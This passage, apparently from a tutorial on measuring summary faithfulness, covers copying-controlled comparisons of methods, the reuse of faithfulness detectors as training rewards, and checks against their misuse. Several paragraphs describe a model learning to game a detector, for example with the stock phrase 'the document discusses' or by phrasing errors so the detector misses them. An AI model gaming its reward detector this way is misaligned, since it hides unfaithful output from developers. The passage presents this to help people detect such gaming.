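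Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked in *Faithful or Extractive?* whether methods presented as making summaries more faithful had only made them copy more from the source text. As a control, they built a curve showing how faithful summaries are at each level of copying. A new method has to beat the curve at its own level of copying. Suppose a method raises faithfulness from 75% to 85% but also copies more. If the control reaches 86% at that level of copying, the method does no better than extra copying alone would.

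The baseline system and several recent methods failed this test because none consistently beat the control. However, the trade-off can be avoided. Ladhak and colleagues trained a selector to choose a faithful but reworded summary from several candidates for each document. On two datasets, people rated the selected summaries as more faithful than the baseline's, even though the selected summaries copied less. The models are old, but comparing methods at equal levels of copying is still a useful test for any new method.

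A model trained on a detector's scores can also learn to exploit the detector's weaknesses. Adding a stock phrase such as "the document discusses" raised several detectors' scores without making the text more faithful, so a model rewarded by one of them could learn to use the phrase everywhere. As training continues, a larger share of the model's remaining errors will be ones the detector misses.

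This also makes the correction formula inaccurate if the developer keeps using the old error rates. Suppose that 5% of claims are still unfaithful after training, but the model now phrases them so that the detector from the start of this section misses every one. With its 10% false-alarm rate, the detector flags 9.5% of all claims, all of them faithful, and the formula estimates the rate of unfaithful claims as slightly below zero. Developers therefore need to measure the error rates again, on newly labelled output, after each round of training.

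When a detector's score is used as a training reward, a second detector kept out of training can reveal whether the model is exploiting the first. It probably is if the first detector's score keeps rising while the second's stalls or falls. The two should differ in kind, because detectors with similar training may share weaknesses. For example, a small classifier could supply the rewards, and a strong LLM judge from another developer could check a sample of the outputs.

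To guard against summaries that say too little, a developer can reward the model for completeness, as FineSurE measures it, as well as for faithfulness. Multiplying the two scores works better than adding them, since a summary that scores zero on either then gets no reward. In the table above, the first summary would score 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the second 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The copied source would still score 1, so the developer also needs to limit length or penalize copying. Too strong a penalty for copying would encourage the model to reword things that should stay exact, such as doses.

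Human checks remain necessary and must include outputs that the detector passed. People who read only flagged outputs will find false alarms but none of the unfaithful outputs that the detector missed. If 1% of the passed outputs are unfaithful, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.
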